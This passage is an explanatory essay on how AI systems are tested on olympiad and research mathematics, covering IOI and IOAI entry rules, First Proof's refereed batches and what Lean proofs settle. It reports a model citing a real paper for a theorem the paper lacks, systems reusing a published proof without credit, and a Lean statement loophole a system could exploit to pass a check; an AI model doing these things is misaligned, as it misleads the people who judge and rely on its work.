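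The committee agreed on rules within days. The company on site could say IOI staff had verified that its system had no meaningful human help and kept to the pupils' time and submission limits. The remote companies had to say that nobody had supervised them or verified whether people helped their systems. All three had to wait a week after the closing ceremony before publishing, get the IOI's approval for their wording, and leave other AI companies out of their announcements. The committee also asked them to describe all human interaction in as much detail as possible.

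It is sensible to distinguish on-site from remote entries, because a contest server can enforce a deadline and count submissions from anywhere but can't detect whether an engineer suggested an idea. In a later straw poll, delegates supported holding an AI competition by 32 votes to 1, with a strong push to allow only on-site entries. The scientific committee also wanted the IOI to recognise only on-site results.

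The AI companies were paying large sums under private sponsorship agreements, and the committee planned to apologise to the national delegations for the lack of transparency.

By 2026 the IMO had an official assessment for AI answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help during the test and that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for marking, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Xiaohongshu's perfect score therefore has better support than the four perfect scores that the investor Deedy Das reported from his own test. But if a system runs on its owner's computers, organisers have the same difficulty enforcing the ban as the IOI had with its remote entrants.

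The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), in which school pupils solve machine-learning problems, wrote more detailed rules for August 2026. IOAI's *AI Model Track* sets two six-hour sessions alongside the pupils' contest, each with three tasks, and allows up to 50 submissions per task. A person may start the system with a short prompt and restart it with another if it stops, but the organisers write both prompts.

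Each organisation runs its system on its own hardware. The code the system submits then runs on a common platform with one graphics processor. This gives every solution the same computing power when it runs, but doesn't limit how much a system uses to find the solution.

To prevent silent withdrawal, the rules forbid entrants to withdraw once they have taken part in a session. An organisation that does badly may appear on the leaderboard under a pseudonym, but then can't win a medal. Readers can see how many systems failed, though not always whose they were. Each organisation may enter up to three systems, so an organisation with one good result and two bad ones could still put its name only to the good one.

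To win a medal, an organisation must also give the jury a timestamped record of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. The jury keeps the record confidential, which protects trade secrets but means outsiders have to trust the jury. Each organisation may nominate a juror, subject to the organisers' approval, so the jury isn't entirely independent of the entrants.

### First Proof, an exam built for machines

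First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, used new problems instead of adapting a pupils' contest. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten research problems with unpublished solutions and gave anyone a week to try them with AI. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some answers were almost impossible to check and that it was hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that it had sometimes suggested that its model retry promising strategies. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the rules forbade this but the organisers had not enforced them.

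In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves on ten more research problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried the problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten, so the test was probably harder for AI than a random sample of such problems.

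ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses took part. A harness is a program that calls one or more models many times and combines their work. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to answer without human help. The organisers capped each answer at 12 pages. They set no limit on computation but required a log of the tokens used.

Thirty experts met at Harvard in June to mark the answers, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each answer. They gave it a verdict like a mathematics journal's instead of points: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however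 badly written.

This scale avoids some of the problems with milestones in an olympiad marking scheme. The referees judged how much work remained on the route the system had taken, so they didn't need to foresee every route. The table shows the editors' final decisions, based on the referees' reports.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
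| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Either of the two highest grades counted as a pass, and seven problems received at least one passing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people who worked on the UCLA system, warns that this isn't a 70% score for any one system. ProofCouncil did best, with six passes, and might have had a seventh if server errors hadn't stopped it from answering one problem. It relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed one more problem than that model did alone, at 27 times the cost.

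The difference of one pass is weak evidence that ProofCouncil was better. If a system could solve 55% of all such problems, its score on ten of them would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. First Proof's careful marking limits its sample size, since thirty experts needed two days to assess 39 answers.

An answer could also pass without solving the whole problem. One problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The contributors' proof covered only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values, and showed that it could fail for most values above 1/3. The referees found this correct and novel, and recommended minor revisions. A marking scheme based on the contributors' approach might have given it very few points.

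The referees often saw answers that worked out routine steps in detail but gave only a vague phrase or a citation for the hardest step. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a real paper that contains no such theorem. On another problem, it treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-expert would struggle to find. A marker who checked only a few routine steps would have overrated both answers.

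Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a published proof, and two of them didn't cite it. One kept the original author's terminology and labels. The referees passed all three answers because the mathematics was correct, although a journal would probably have rejected such copying. The passes are evidence that these systems could adapt a known proof to a new setting, but not that they came up with its main idea.

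### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported a third test, with five systems and ten new problems. This time the referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, and could give negative marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a problem the system declined to answer. This scale works much like a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

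ProofCouncil, now using newer models, got nine problems right. GPT-6 Astra got seven and a harness called MerLean got four. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, got three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, so it could still contain minor errors.

Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Every answer from Humanize contained major errors. Negative marking penalizes wrong answers more than declined ones, but the headline figures count only correct answers, so Siege gets no credit for declining.

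First Proof also reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each got two more problems right than in June. That implies ProofCouncil got seven right in June, but the editors' decisions show six passes. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The drop in cost is clearer, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

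Writing was still a weakness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition. If each answer had received only an overall mark, a reader couldn't tell whether a system had lost points for an error in the proof or for failing to explain the proof.

Once the problems are public, other developers can try them but can't easily repeat the marking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system on the October problems and used a language model to compare the results with the published answers. The paper says these grades are not proof reviews, so they shouldn't be ranked beside the referees' scores.

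For the second batch, First Proof's organisers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to inform people about systems the public could use. The results are therefore useful to a mathematician choosing a tool, but unlike company announcements, they don't show what the strongest unreleased models can do.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Much of the referees' work was checking whether the proofs were correct. A proof assistant such as Lean, which AxiomProver used for the Putnam problems, can do this automatically. Its kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its length or style and gives no partial credit.

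*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) identifies five functions of refereeing and concludes that a proof assistant such as Lean performs one of them and part of another. Lean can also list the axioms, or basic assumptions, on which a proof depends. But a person still has to judge whether the proof explains anything, whether the result is interesting, and whether the writer took the main idea from someone else.

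Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it does. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. If a system has to find a natural number n for which n − 5 + 5 does not equal n, it can answer 3 and Lean will accept the proof, even though no such number exists in ordinary arithmetic. This mistake is easy to see in a one-line statement but would be much harder to notice in a long chain of definitions.

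The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 avoided this problem. Experts had written and vetted the formal statement long before anyone had a proof, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof was of exactly that statement. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the hypothesis was true before a complete human-readable proof existed.

New statements take more work to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They considered it normal for mathematics at this level that OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

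A checked proof doesn't show how often the system fails. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so its claimed success rate was about 9%. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that another system solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If attempts, including failed ones, cost an average of $300, each solution cost nearly $12,000.

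### What to report with a score

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics. Some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks with some success rate and at some level of quality. A developer who announces an exam result should replace each "some" with a fact. For exams in general, the most useful facts are these:

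- The models, tools, prompts and reference material in the system, and whether the public can use it. Without these, a customer can't tell whether she could get the same result.
- How long the system ran, how many tokens it used and what the whole test cost, including discarded attempts. Any claim about speed or efficiency depends on this.
- Every action by a person after the developer saw the questions, including translation and hints. This protects the claim that the system worked on its own.
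- The number of attempts and submissions, the feedback after each one, and how the system chose its final answers. A reader needs these to judge whether it can recognise a correct answer without the examiner's help.
- Results for all the problems and all the runs, with wrong answers and blanks counted separately. A success rate means little without the failures, and a claim that the system knows its limits needs the blanks.
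- When the questions became public and when the model's training data ended, to support a claim that the questions were new to it.
- The answers themselves, the marking rules, and who marked them and whether they knew the source. For a machine-checked proof, this includes the formal statement and who compared it with the original question. These support the mark itself.
- The people in any comparison group, and the conditions under which they sat the exam. "Better than 90% of candidates" is otherwise impossible to interpret.
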